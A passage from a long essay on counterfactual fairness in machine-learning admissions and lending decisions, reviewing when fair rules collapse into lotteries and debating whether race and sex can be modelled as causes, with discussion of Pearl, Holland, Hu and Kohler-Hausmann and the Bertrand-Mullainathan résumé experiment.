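The proof fails if an applicant's score completely determines what they would have scored in the other group. Suppose everyone would score exactly 10 points more in group 0 than in group 1. This happened in the earlier test example when r, the correlation between a person's two potential scores, was 1. Group 0 averaged 60 and group 1 averaged 50. A college with places for half its applicants could set cut-offs of 60 for group 0 and 50 for group 1, and everyone above their own group's cut-off would also have been above the other group's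 cut-off if they had belonged to that group.

This rule is not necessarily dominated. If graduation chances rise with scores, and a group 0 applicant who scored 60 is at least as likely to graduate as a group 1 applicant who scored 50, the rule is the best possible one for a decision-maker whose weight on diversity, λ, equals the difference between those two applicants' chances. Counterfactual fairness then amounts to choosing that weight.

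The first theorem is consistent with this because it assumes that people with the same actual score would have had a range of different scores had they belonged to the other group. A constant shift violates that assumption, as do the models researchers usually choose, which have a single additive error term. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect constant shifts to be rare, since race probably affects test scores in complicated ways that differ between people.

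They are probably right, but a very small difference then matters a great deal under the exact definition. If the two potential scores are jointly normal, we can calculate how many applicants would get a different decision if they belonged to the other group, when the college uses cut-offs of 60 and 50.

| Correlation r | Applicants whose decision would change |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0% |
| 0.99 | 4.5% |
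| 0.9 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 33% |

The cut-offs are perfectly fair at r = 1, but at r = 0.99 they violate the definition and the college must use a lottery instead. The college could not determine from any data which value is correct. If it has good reason to think that r is high, it would do better to accept a small percentage of changed decisions, much as Russell and colleagues do by requiring fairness only within a tolerance.

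### Does the 2017 method escape?

The lottery result concerns rules that use an applicant's observed features. It also applies to the algorithm of Kusner and colleagues, which predicts from background variables, because the algorithm has to infer those variables from the record. Its predictions therefore depend only on observed features.

The woman from group 1 who scored 60 is 10 points above her group's average. Suppose a score is the group's average plus ability plus luck, that ability and luck vary equally, and that her luck would have been different in the other group. Then r is 0.5, and the method's best estimate of her ability is half her lead, or +5. If her ability really is about +5, her counterpart would score about 5 points above group 0's average, and the method would estimate the counterpart's ability at only +2.5. The estimate changes with her group even though her ability doesn't,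 so the reported prediction is unfair under the definition.

This does not happen with a deterministic (Level 3) model such as the red-car one, because the insurer would calculate the same aggressiveness for a driver and her counterpart. A Level 2 model such as Fair K is only approximately fair if the noise in a student's results would have been different for the counterpart. The approximation improves as the record contains more information about the student. The method therefore avoids the problem only under its strongest and least testable assumptions.

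The example also suggests that the definition measures the wrong thing. Anyone with a very high score has probably been lucky, so a counterpart whose luck is drawn again will tend to do worse. The definition counts that loss as an effect of the group. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, give an example in which interviewers rate job applicants without bias. The ratings have the same distribution in both groups, but each person has a separate error term for each group. The lottery result then suggests that an employer who treats the route through the ratings as unfair cannot use them. Jørgensen and colleagues reasonably conclude that the requirement is too strong.

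One remedy is the looser standard of Generali Lince and colleagues, which compares people with the same ability instead of starting from the record. Under this standard, the college can admit everyone who beats their own group's average. If ability and luck are distributed identically in both groups, people with the same ability have the same chance of a place in either group before their luck is determined. The college doesn't need a lottery, but someone has to decide which parts of a person's background count as ability and which as luck.

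### Predictions and decisions

Silva also distinguishes predictions from decisions, which might help. A college can predict an applicant's first-year grades, and it can decide whether to offer a place. The predictions for different applicants are reasonably independent, but the decisions are linked because a place for one applicant is a place that another doesn't get. He thinks the college should make fair predictions first and then allocate places by a fixed rule not learned from past decisions. The rule can include other aims, such as a minimum intake from a particular background. Silva admits that the abstract of the 2017 paper used the two terms interchangeably, which he says creates confusion.

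The separation does help avoid Pareto dominance. If a fair prediction ranks applicants within each group by their chance of graduating, the college can set each group's cut-off to suit its view of diversity. With a constant shift of 10 points, it could admit group 0 applicants above 62 and group 1 applicants above 48. That rule is not dominated either if someone values diversity enough.

But the final decisions would no longer be counterfactually fair. A group 1 applicant with 50 gets a place, while her counterpart with 60 does not. That may be acceptable, since the college has openly chosen to favour group 1, but people complain about the places they didn't get, not about the predictions. Distinguishing predictions from decisions doesn't avoid the lottery either. The proof uses only the fact that each type's number equals the average of its counterparts' numbers, so it also applies when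 the numbers are predicted grades. Where it shows that every applicant must have the same predicted grade, the college can't use those grades to rank them.

### Changing the aims instead of the rules

Nilforoshan and colleagues would put the preference for diversity directly into the college's aims and then choose the best rule without any causal constraint. They leave λ arbitrary, and Jørgensen and colleagues propose a way to set it. The college first chooses essential features, which it would be legitimate to use even if they were strongly correlated with the protected attribute. Its aims are fair if someone who knew those features could not serve the aims better by also learning the attribute. If the aims fail this test, the college changes them until they pass.

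They tried this on a simulated mathematics department that admits half of its 100,000 applicants, with mathematics test scores as the essential feature. To pass, the department had to subtract 0.07 from the value of admitting each majority applicant.

| | Original aims | Adjusted aims |
|---|---|---|
| Graduates | 25,670 | 25,573 |
| Minority students admitted | 11,057 | 13,114 |
| Minority graduates | 5,067 | 5,461 |

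The department ends up with 97 fewer graduates overall but 394 more from the minority. This is a much better result than a lottery, though it still depends on the choice of essential feature. If the department had chosen graduation itself, its original aims would have passed unchanged. So someone must still judge which likenesses matter, but that judgement now goes into the list of essential features instead of the causal graph.

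Jørgensen and colleagues also show that counterfactual fairness can be too weak. Suppose taking parental leave is the protected attribute, and an employer wants to avoid hiring people who will take it. Future leave has no effect on what applicants write in their applications, so the employer can guess from age and gender who is likely to take leave, reject those people, and still satisfy counterfactual fairness.

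*Measuring, Interpreting, and Improving Fairness of Algorithms using Causal Inference* (2023) accepts that the causal criteria lead to dominated rules and changes the counterfactual. Its criterion compares each group's graduation rate under the college's rule with the rate if the college did not exist. A range of undominated rules can satisfy this criterion. It measures the college's effect on each group's graduation rate, but a rejected applicant can no longer use it to learn whether her race made a difference.

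### The applicant who will face prejudice later

Counterfactual fairness removes the effects of past disadvantage from a prediction, but the disadvantage may continue. Silva thinks this objection is more fundamental than those about causal assumptions. The law-school applicant whose disability halves her study time will still have the disability as a student. A business owner may borrow money to open a shop in a place where customers avoid people of his ethnicity. If the prediction ignores these facts, the student may fail her course and the owner may be left with debts, so it isn't obvious that admitting her or lending to him helps them.

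In *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a related distinction between fair actions and fair outcomes. A job-training programme may admit two groups equally, but problems with transport, childcare or money may prevent more people in one group from finishing. In the training data they analysed, one group's probability of getting an internship was nearly 20 per cent lower than another's.

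Equal actions and equal outcomes can be incompatible. Suppose applicants with the same record have the following chances of getting a degree somewhere.

| | If admitted | If refused |
|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 80% | 50% |
| Group 1 | 60% | 30% |

If the college admits both groups at the same rate, group 0 always ends up 20 percentage points ahead. To bring both groups' outcomes to 60 per cent, it would have to admit everyone in group 1 and only a third of group 0. Bian and colleagues also define counterfactual versions of both kinds of fairness, which compare a person with their counterpart. Since the aims usually conflict, they look for rules that no other rule beats on both kinds of fairness, and among those they prefer rules with better overall results.

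Silva replies to the objection by noting that the business owner is more likely to fail but not certain to. A bank could first use an ordinary prediction to screen out extreme cases, and then rank the remaining applicants by their counterfactually fair scores. More importantly, he questions the assumption that the person who fails will bear most of the consequences. An admissions officer makes this assumption when turning a student away for her own good. Society could share those consequences instead. Governments or charities could fund part of a loan, tax incentives could encourage banks to take the risk, and universities could make it easy for a struggling student to transfer to a more suitable course.

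A causal model can help estimate how large such a fund should be. Suppose prejudice raises the business owner's chance of default from 10 to 30 per cent, and a fair predictor averages the two and gives 20. If the bank lends to 100 people like him, 30 will default, compared with 10 without the prejudice. A guarantee covering the 20 extra defaults would leave the bank no worse off than if there were no prejudice. Without a guarantee, the bank and the borrowers pay for the customers' prejudice, and a bank competing with less scrupulous lenders may not be willing to do so for long.

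The screening step is harder to defend. The ordinary prediction includes the effect of prejudice, so the bank will screen out some applicants whose counterparts would have passed. Silva can answer that counterfactual fairness applies to the scores, not to the bank's whole procedure. But the bank screens out the applicants whom prejudice harms most, and they never benefit from a fair score.

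## Is there a fact about what someone would be like with another race or sex?

Every calculation so far has taken for granted that a rejected applicant has a counterfactual counterpart, and that the difficulty lies in finding out what the counterpart's record would say. Some statisticians, lawyers and philosophers think there is nothing to find out. They have three different complaints, which people often run together:

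- Nobody could manipulate a person's race or sex, so neither can be a cause.
- Someone with another race would be a different person.
- Race and sex are not separable from the things that causal models treat as their effects.

Answering one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. For example, if scientists found a way to change a person's race, we could still ask whether race is separable from its supposed effects.

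### Must a cause be something we can manipulate?

The statistician Paul Holland made the complaint about manipulation in 1986. He defined the effect of a treatment on a person as the difference between what happens to them with the treatment and without it, which makes sense only if the person could have been in either condition. Holland compared three explanations of a student's success in an exam: her teacher coached her, she studied, and she is a woman. The teacher might not have coached her, so that explanation is causal. Studying is a harder case because it is voluntary. But being a woman is an attribute, and Holland thought the third explanation could mean only that women did better in the exam than men. He and the statistician Donald Rubin summed up this view in the motto "no causation without manipulation".

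Holland required only that manipulating a cause be possible in principle, so an unethical or hopelessly impractical experiment still counts. Anyone who disagrees with him therefore has to argue that something can be a cause even if no experiment could assign it, since his view already allows for experiments we can't carry out in practice.

Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour took this position in a 2014 commentary, "Race and Sex Are Causes". In *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020) list them with Pearl among the writers who see no principled reason to deny that something is a cause just because we cannot manipulate it. The commentary discussed work by Tyler VanderWeele and Whitney Robinson on how to interpret statistical estimates about race. In *Upon what to intervene?*, VanderWeele and Robinson agreed with most of the commentary but replied that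 its real target was Rubin and Holland. VanderWeele and Robinson had never denied that race and sex are causes, and had only wanted to interpret the estimates without imagining that anyone alters race itself.

Pearl (2018), in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?*, argues that a variable can be a cause even if no one can manipulate it. It is a cause if other variables respond to it, as height and hormone levels respond to sex. His main example is obesity. Two epidemiologists had argued that its effect on mortality is not well defined, because diet and exercise might bring a person to the same weight but change their risk of death by different amounts. Pearl replies that those differences are effects of diet and exercise. The effect of obesity itself, he says, depends only on how the body responds to being obese, regardless of how the person became obese, so the imaginary intervention that defines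 this effect doesn't specify a diet or an exercise plan.

He compares this to air pressure. Nobody can change the pressure of a gas without also changing its volume, its temperature or the amount of gas. Yet tyre pressure clearly affects how bumpy a ride is, and drivers can say so without mentioning temperature.

This is a good answer to Holland, but race has no agreed definition like the one for pressure. Physicists can say what pressure is (the rate at which the gas transfers momentum to a wall) without saying how it came about, so everyone knows which quantity the imaginary intervention changes. Pearl accepts that body-mass index is only a coarse proxy for obesity, which ideally we would describe with a list of many factors. For race, people disagree about what belongs on the list.

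Pearl also notes that some instructions are only partly specified, such as "paint the wall red or blue". A counterfactual based on such an instruction has a range of answers unless we add assumptions. "Had she been white" may be a counterfactual of this kind, since there are many ways of being white, and they lead to very different school records.

### Would it be the same person?

Holland later gave a more personal version of his view, which Marcellesi (2013), in *Is race a cause?*, quotes. As a white person, Holland thought it would be "close to ridiculous" to ask what would have happened to him had he been Black. Marcellesi sets out the argument behind this remark in steps, which we can shorten a little:

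1. Race is a necessary property, so a person of one race could not have been of another.
2. Therefore no statement beginning "had she been of another race" can be true, except trivially. (On the usual theories, a conditional that starts from something impossible is true whatever follows, so it tells us nothing.)
3. Therefore race has no defined effect on any individual.
4. Every cause has a defined effect on individuals.
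5. Therefore race is not a cause.

Marcellesi rejects steps 1 and 4. Against step 4, he points out that Holland's approach also rules out a child's achievement at primary school as a cause of their choice of secondary school, because it is hard to imagine achievement as a treatment in an experiment. But achievement obviously does affect the choice, if only because it determines which schools will admit the child, so Holland's definition must leave out some causes.

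That is convincing, but it isn't enough to defend counterfactual fairness, which requires more than race being a cause in some sense. If nothing informative can be true of a person's counterpart of another race or sex, the definition has no content.

The argument therefore depends more on step 1. Marcellesi argues that its defenders support it only with the rule about manipulation, and that it is implausible that something could have happened only if an experiment could have made it happen. He also describes an experiment that might satisfy the rule. Thirty days after conception, scientists would randomly assign biological features to embryos by genetic engineering, and assign environments by swapping embryos between mothers. The experiment would be morally objectionable and is beyond present technology, but it doesn't seem to break any law of nature. Marcellesi admits that it would not assign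 race if race depends partly on who someone's biological parents are.

The experiment has another drawback for counterfactual fairness. The child would grow up in a different family and probably a different neighbourhood, with some different genes. If a lender compared the applicant with this child as an adult, the two would have very little of their background in common.

A defender of the definition could give up the claim that the counterpart is the same person, since the mathematics requires only the same background variables. But part of the definition's appeal was that an applicant is rightly compared with herself. If the counterpart is someone else who resembles her in certain respects, we have to justify the choice of respects, which was Westen's original objection.

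Marcellesi also argues that we can't explain discrimination without treating race as a cause. He imagines a society in which a single employer pays members of group A 30 per cent less than members of group B for equivalent jobs, although the workers have the same degrees, experience and skills. The obvious explanation of an A's low wage is that she is an A and the employer thinks As' work is worth less. It also seems right that she would have earned more as a B. Anyone who denies that race can be a cause needs a different explanation, usually one based on how the employer perceives her. But we can easily picture the same worker as a B because Marcellesi stipulates that race has had no effect on anyone's qualifications, so nothing else about her has to change.

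### Changing race while everything else stays the same

In her 2019 article "Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination", Kohler-Hausmann, who teaches law and sociology at Yale, argued that this way of thinking about discrimination is a mistake. The article criticizes, among other things, Pearl's statement that the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same". According to the blog post *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem*, the criticism is that Pearl treats race as skin colour or some other physical trait. If race is instead a position in society, which affects where people live and how schools treat them, it can't change while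 everything else stays the same.

In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (Phenomenal World, 2019), Lily Hu quotes Kohler-Hausmann, her later co-author, on the ideal experiment. The experimenter would remove the average differences that come from "the real lived institutions of racial orders". In Kohler-Hausmann's view, this removes much of what race is before anyone tests whether race matters.

A reader's comment on the blog post gives the example of an employer who bans afros and other high-volume hairstyles and enforces the ban equally against everyone. If we hold hairstyle fixed and change only race, the employer's decisions stay the same, so the test finds no discrimination, even though the rule burdens Black employees more.

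This is a good objection to Pearl's sentence, but counterfactual fairness lets income, schooling and exam results change along with race. Hu considers path-specific methods, which also allow such changes, and asks who the counterpart would be. In Hu's example, Jamal is a Black job applicant with a grade-point average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. Hu describes three white counterparts, all called Greg.

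| What changes besides race | Greg's school | Greg's average |
|---|---|---|
| Only the name | The same | 3.7 |
| Grades, by the gap between Black and white students at Jamal's school | The same | 3.9 |
| School, and grades by the national gap | A mostly white school nearby | 3.82 |

Suppose the employer calls back everyone with an average of at least 3.85. It has treated Jamal unfairly if his counterpart is the Greg with 3.9, but not if his counterpart is either of the other Gregs. Hu argues that causal facts can't settle which Greg is the right counterpart, because all the gaps are equally real. People decide what racial equality requires and then choose the comparison that fits, so she wonders what the causal reasoning adds.

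The counterfactual adds something once the question is precise. We might ask what the employer would have done on seeing a white-sounding name, how Jamal would have done as a white student at his own school, or how he would have done had he been white from birth. Evidence bears on each of these. For the second, the gap at his school is a better guide than the national gap. But Hu is right that "had Jamal been white" could refer to any of these questions, and that we can't use data to decide which one to ask.

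### Causes and constituents

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann make the more radical objection in their joint paper that a more precise question won't help, because causal models require a kind of independence that race and sex don't have.

Modularity is the assumption that we can change each variable or mechanism in a causal model without altering the others. Analysts rely on it heavily when they separate direct from indirect effects. For example, the controlled direct effect of sex in a mathematics department compares men and women as if everyone had applied there. The comparison applies to the actual department only if the department would still treat men and women as it does now when as many women as men applied.

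Modularity is reasonable for causes and effects that exist separately, such as a thrown rock and the window that breaks a moment later. But some relations are constitutive, meaning that one thing is part of what makes another the thing it is. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule rather than causing it, and neither comes first. The two relations are easy to confuse because both can answer the question "why?" John is Catholic because his parents raised him in the Church, which is a cause. He is also Catholic because he believes certain things and goes to Mass, which is what being Catholic consists of.

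Hu and Kohler-Hausmann ask what would happen if we modelled Catholicism the way researchers model sex. The diagram has arrows from "Catholic" to belief in papal infallibility, belief in the resurrection of Christ and attendance at Sunday Mass, and from each of these to some outcome, such as getting a job. The direct effect of being Catholic is what remains when we hold these beliefs and practices fixed. It is hard to say what that would be, because the pope's role is part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is. Modularity also implies that if all Catholics gave up Sunday Mass and went to a synagogue on Saturdays instead, "Catholic" would still mean what it means today and keep all its other effects.

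They accept that a Catholic can reject some doctrines. Their example is Clara, a Catholic who rejects Pope Francis and hasn't been to Mass since she was six. Papal infallibility is still a Catholic doctrine, whatever Clara believes. The doctrine helps constitute the religion at the level of society.

Pearl's models of the Berkeley admissions have arrows from sex to career objectives and to choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to these models using the example of mathematics, which they call "a male-y thing". More men than women apply to study it, society encourages boys more than girls to see it as a suitable career, and decision-makers associate it with men. In their view, these patterns are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman, not separate effects of a bodily trait.

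Their argument for this uses an example about earlobes. Imagine an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because her childhood bully had them. This is irrational and perhaps unkind, but it is not the special wrong we call discrimination, because attached earlobes mean nothing in our society. If society treated people with attached earlobes as unsuited to mathematics and steered them towards the humanities, rejecting them for their earlobes would be discrimination. So rejecting someone for her sex is discriminatory because of social patterns like these, the same patterns that the model draws as separate effects of sex.

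### Testing the argument

We can write the argument as follows:

1. A causal model can tell us the effects of sex only if it is modular.
2. If one thing is part of what makes another what it is, we cannot change the part and assume that the whole stays the same, so the two are not modular.
3. Social patterns, such as men's predominance in mathematics, are part of what makes sex the category that matters for discrimination.
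4. Causal models of discrimination treat those same patterns as separate effects of sex.
5. Therefore these models are not modular and cannot tell us the effects of sex.

Premise 1, that the models need modularity, is true of Pearl's method. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had already questioned modularity with the example of a carburettor, where the same parts appear in several equations, so nobody can change one equation alone. Pearl replied that we can still imagine holding one part fixed. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann answer that a social category may turn into something else when we hold it fixed. In the same way, a water molecule that loses a hydrogen atom becomes a hydroxide ion, with different properties.

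The objection is more serious for path-specific definitions than for the basic definition of counterfactual fairness. Calculating a direct effect requires more modularity because it holds things like choice of department fixed, whereas the basic definition lets everything downstream of sex change too. Suppose people steer a woman away from mathematics. Whether this steering is part of what being a woman means or an effect of being one, it changes when her sex does, so her counterpart may well be the same on either view.

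Premise 2, that changing a part can change the whole, is true of some parts and not others, depending on how central the part is. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann count departments among the things that constitute a university, but a university that closes its classics department is still a university, and its effect on local rents is probably much the same. They leave aside how to determine what constitutes what, and say only that if papal infallibility is constitutive of Catholicism, then it isn't modular.

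Premise 3 depends on the earlobe example, which shows convincingly that social patterns explain why sex discrimination is a special wrong. But those patterns might be the circumstances that make it so harmful to reject people for their sex, rather than part of what sex is. Refusing someone water is much worse in a desert, but the desert isn't part of the person. On this view, a modeller can treat sex as a recorded trait and change it for one applicant while leaving in place the patterns that give it social importance.

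Premise 4 seems the weakest. In the Berkeley models, choice of department is what one applicant wrote on her form, but what supposedly helps constitute sex is a pattern across society, in which more men than women choose mathematics. A woman who applies to mathematics is no less a woman, just as Clara is still a Catholic, and her application hardly changes what mathematics means to anyone. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann anticipate this reply, and say that we care about people like Clara only because we can learn from data about them how categories are related in general. That may be true of social science, but counterfactual fairness is meant to answer an individual's complaint about her own case.

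The argument is therefore much stronger against counterfactuals about whole populations. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann mention two: what the effect of sex would be if men and women applied to mathematics at the same rate, and what the effect of race would be if Black families had the same incomes and neighbourhoods as white families. In those worlds "woman" and "Black" would mean something different, and equations we estimated in this world might no longer hold. It seems easier to say whether a department, in society as it is, would have admitted a particular woman if she had been a man, though we still have to specify what else about her changes when we change her sex.

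### What a modeller has to specify

Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, list ten kinds of assumption that a modeller should make explicit before evaluating a statement such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." We can group them as follows.

| What to specify | The question in Nora's case |
|---|---|
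| The category | What is race, and what makes Nora Latina? |
| The grounds for that view | Why prefer it to its rivals, and whom did the modeller consult? |
| The method | Does the modeller compare possible worlds or use a causal model, and would the other method give a different answer? |
| The standard of similarity | Which facts about Nora stay fixed, and is it socially reasonable to fix them? |
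| The simplification | What gets lost when a single variable stands for race? |
| The context and consequences | How does race work in society, and could this way of modelling it hinder efforts against racial injustice? |

The row about method refers to an older theory by the philosophers David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker. On this theory, a counterfactual is true if its outcome occurs in the possible worlds where its condition holds that are most similar to ours. But similarity is vague. It seems true that if President Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust, yet a world where that happened would be very different from ours. In Nora's case, we might count a world as similar if only her form is different, or we might count one where she has had the kind of life that white applicants typically have. A causal model uses equations instead of ranking worlds by similarity,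 but Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the equations also reflect somebody's point of view.

Kasirzadeh and Smart also argue that the leading theories of race don't suit counterfactual fairness. Racial sceptics think that races don't exist, so there is nothing to change. Constructivists think that history and power created races, and on this view, they say, race arguably can't vary apart from the purpose of fighting injustice. They reject the remaining theory, that race is a biological attribute, as scientifically outdated.

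They dismiss constructivism too quickly. Money is also a social creation, and we can sensibly ask what someone would have done with more of it. If a society assigns people to races, we can ask how it would have treated someone if it had assigned them to a different race.

Their list of questions is still useful. The statement about Nora is true or false only relative to the answers. Defenders of counterfactual fairness can accept this, since the 2017 definition already depends on a model that somebody has to supply. But two careful modellers could answer the questions differently and reach opposite conclusions about Nora, and the list gives us no way to choose between them.

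### Race as shorthand for many changes

Kusner and colleagues had responded to such doubts in 2017. They accepted that variables for race and sex simplify complex events, but thought it counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. In their view, an intervention on race is a "notational shortcut" for a combination of narrower interventions, each of which might be possible by itself even if nobody could carry them all out together. For example, we could change the name on Jamal's application, send him to another school, or give his parents a different income. Kusner and colleagues also interpret experiments that randomise the names on job applications as interventions on one aspect of race, how others perceive it.

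This is a sensible way to understand the variable, and it answers the complaint that nobody can manipulate race as a whole. But it leaves open which interventions the shorthand stands for. If the shorthand covers only the name, Jamal's counterpart has an average of 3.7, and if it also covers his school, the counterpart might have 3.82. Kasirzadeh and Smart object to the example of perception on similar grounds, because people do not agree on what they perceive when they perceive race.

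The choice also affects which effects are direct. The school's influence on the employer's decision is part of the direct effect of race if the school is part of the combination, but indirect if the school is a separate variable. To write out the combination in full, a modeller would have to list what race consists of, which is the kind of account that Hu and Kohler-Hausmann say is missing.

Silva is less patient with the objection. In a footnote to his 2024 paper, he calls one version of it an "old favorite zombie". This is the argument that because race has many aspects, and it isn't obvious that any single intervention could control them all, we can't meaningfully speak of any aspect of race as a cause. Silva refers readers to research on the causal effects of composite variables, including work on obesity, and declines to discuss the matter further. He also quotes Cosma Shalizi's remark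 that many of the statisticians who deny that race and sex are causes have worked for the Educational Testing Service. Shalizi suggests that the organisation has an interest in denying that race or sex affects anyone's score on the SAT, a college entrance test. Holland did work there, but that doesn't affect whether his argument is right.

Silva is correct that something complex can be a cause. A person's diet is complex, and it affects their health. But Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection doesn't depend on complexity. It would apply even to a category with only two constituents, if changing one of them altered what the category was. They accept that we can change one feature of one person and observe how a decision-maker reacts, but they deny that the result is the effect of race or sex in isolation from that feature. Silva's footnote doesn't address this.

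### Diagrams of what makes up a group

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would still use formal models. They propose diagrams of constitutive relations, which would show how social practices, beliefs and regularities together make a category what it is. A diagram of sex might include the practice of steering girls away from mathematics and the association of mathematics with men. The counterfactual question would then become how the social meaning of the group would change if some of these elements changed. People could then argue about which ways of acting on the category are wrong.

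This moves attention from the individual to society. The abstract of *Caused by Race or Caused by Racism?* similarly contrasts the effects of race in a statistical model with the effects of racism as sociologists understand them, and warns that different counterfactuals give systematically different results. It mentions assimilation as a difficult case. Suppose a Black applicant has always straightened her hair to get hired. Her white counterpart also has straight hair, so the employer treats them identically and a model may detect no unfairness. But if we compare her life with what it would be like without racism, we see that she would not have had to straighten her hair to get hired.

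Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's paper does not apply a constitutive diagram to a particular decision, but we can apply one to the department described earlier, which deducts a point from women's scores and gives credit for mathematics courses, of which women take fewer. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann think that whether a practice acts on sex itself or on its social meanings makes no difference to whether it is discriminatory. So if the diagram includes the pattern in mathematics, both the deduction and the credit act on sex. This conflicts with the path-specific analysis, under which the credit was acceptable if we considered women's choice of courses fair.

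Hu and Kohler-Hausmann add, though, that acting on sex isn't always wrong, and that we need a moral theory to say when it is. A physics department may have good reason to reward mathematics, but we can't tell from the diagram whether that reason is good enough. The rejected woman also can't use the diagram to find out whether she would have got in without the deduction.

The ban on afros suits the method better. If the diagram includes hairstyles among the things that make up being Black in a particular society, it shows why the employer's rule concerns race even though the employer enforces it equally. Someone using a path-specific model could also find the rule unfair by labelling the route from race through hairstyle as unfair, but only the constitutive diagram gives a reason for that label. An employer could still dispute whether hairstyle belongs in the diagram, and Hu and Kohler-Hausmann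 don't give a test for settling that.

Even if we agreed on a diagram, we would need causal claims to apply it. The claim that a department acts on sex means that its decisions depend on sex, or on something that helps make sex what it is. The diagram can show that the association of mathematics with men is part of what sex means. But to know whether an admissions officer marked a woman down because of that association, we need to know what mark the officer would have given her without it.

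## Can race and sex be modelled as causes after all?

Economists can test how employers respond to an applicant's race without first settling what race is. In an audit study, they send decision-makers matched applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, such as a name, and compare the replies. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan did this with 4,870 fictitious résumés. Résumés with white-sounding names got 50 per cent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

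Even critics of causal models of race tend to accept this result as evidence of racial discrimination. But the experimenters changed only names, not anyone's race, so it isn't obvious why the result is evidence about race at all. Several philosophers and social scientists have tried to explain why it is, and in doing so have tried to say how race or sex could be a cause.

### The résumé experiment

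Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Sunday newspapers in Boston and Chicago, mostly for sales and office work. They usually sent each employer four résumés, two stronger and two weaker. They randomly gave one résumé in each pair a Black-sounding name, such as Lakisha Washington or Jamal Jones, and the other a white-sounding name, such as Emily Walsh or Greg Baker.

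To choose first names, they searched Massachusetts birth certificates for names that were much more common in one racial group than in the other. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race each name suggested. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many people did not hear them as Black names, even though they are distinctively Black according to the birth records.

| Résumés | Callbacks, white-sounding names | Callbacks, Black-sounding names |
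|---|---|---|
| All | 9.65% | 6.45% |
| Weaker | 8.50% | 6.19% |
| Stronger | 10.79% | 6.70% |

A white-sounding name helped applicants about as much as eight extra years of experience. A stronger résumé clearly helped applicants with white-sounding names, but the gain for applicants with Black-sounding names was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

Because the names were assigned at random, they are the only plausible explanation of the gap. This is a claim about an average, so it belongs to the second level of Pearl's ladder and doesn't show which employers discriminated. Employers favoured the white-sounding names for 8.4 per cent of the advertisements and the Black-sounding names for 3.5 per cent. But each employer saw four different résumés, so one that called only Greg may have preferred his work history.

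A name can also suggest social class, and employers might have been reacting to that. Of the Black girls born in Massachusetts with the names used in the experiment, 61 per cent had mothers who had finished high school, compared with 70 per cent of all Black girls born there. For white girls, the figures were 92 and 84 per cent. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether, within each race and sex, names whose bearers had less-educated mothers got fewer callbacks. If anything, they got more, which counts against the class explanation, but the test is weak because each group had only nine names.

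### Perceived race

In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) proposed that studies of discrimination should measure the effect of perceived race instead of actual race. This is consistent with the motto Rubin shared with Holland, "no causation without manipulation", because an experimenter can change what an employer believes about an applicant's race by changing the name on a résumé.

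The proposal also helps to settle what to hold fixed. In *Timing Is Everything*, a blog post about this research, Greiner suggests that the treatment begins when the decision-maker first perceives the trait. Suppose an employer reads Jamal's name, interviews him coldly, and then rejects him for interviewing badly. His exam results came before the employer knew of him, so they stay fixed. His interview performance came afterwards and may be an effect of the employer's perception, so holding it fixed could hide some of the discrimination.

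This gives the résumé experiment a clear meaning, but it covers much less than counterfactual fairness does. The car insurer that ignored race never perceived anyone's race, so its prices would pass a test of perceived race even though they were counterfactually unfair.

Weinberger (2023) makes a related objection in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*. In a simple model of hiring, race affects the decision directly and also through qualifications, because earlier discrimination may have denied the applicant opportunities. We can't replace race in this model with the employer's perception of race, because the employer's perception today doesn't explain why the applicant left school without a diploma. The perceptions of teachers and previous employers might explain it, but then the model needs a separate variable for each of them. Weinberger also thinks the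 proposal requires details that don't matter, since we can conclude that a firm discriminated without knowing how many people read the résumé or when each noticed the name.

### What does someone perceive when they perceive race?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, argue that perceived race is no easier to isolate than race itself. They imagine an anthropologist in a society that believes in witches. The anthropologist shows people a woman moving her lips and waving a small stick. Adding a pointed hat changes how they understand everything else in the scene. They see a witch casting a spell if she wears the hat, and someone talking to herself and waving a branch if she doesn't.

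Psychologists have found that race works in a similar way. For example, people are more likely to see a push as violent if the person pushing is Black. The influence also runs in the other direction, since people are more likely to classify someone in high-status clothes as white.

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply this to a 2022 study of prosecutors by Johann Gaebler and colleagues. The study compared Black and white people whose files matched on charges, number of prior arrests and other details. Prosecutors charged the two groups at similar rates, and the researchers concluded that perceived race had a limited effect. But the same number of arrests may not mean the same thing in both files. Suppose the police arrest Black people for one in ten of their minor offences and white people for one in twenty. Two prior arrests then suggest about 20 offences by a Black defendant and 40 by a white one.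 A prosecutor who knows this might reasonably charge the white defendant more often. Whether that would be discrimination depends on whether defendants are alike when they have the same number of arrests or when they have committed the same number of offences, and the charging data can't determine which definition is right.

This point about what to hold fixed is convincing, but it is a weaker objection to the résumé experiment, because randomising the name captures its whole effect, including any change in how employers read the rest of the page. A stronger résumé helped applicants with Black-sounding names only slightly, which may be an example of such a change, though Bertrand and Mullainathan suggest that some employers might stop reading when they see the name.

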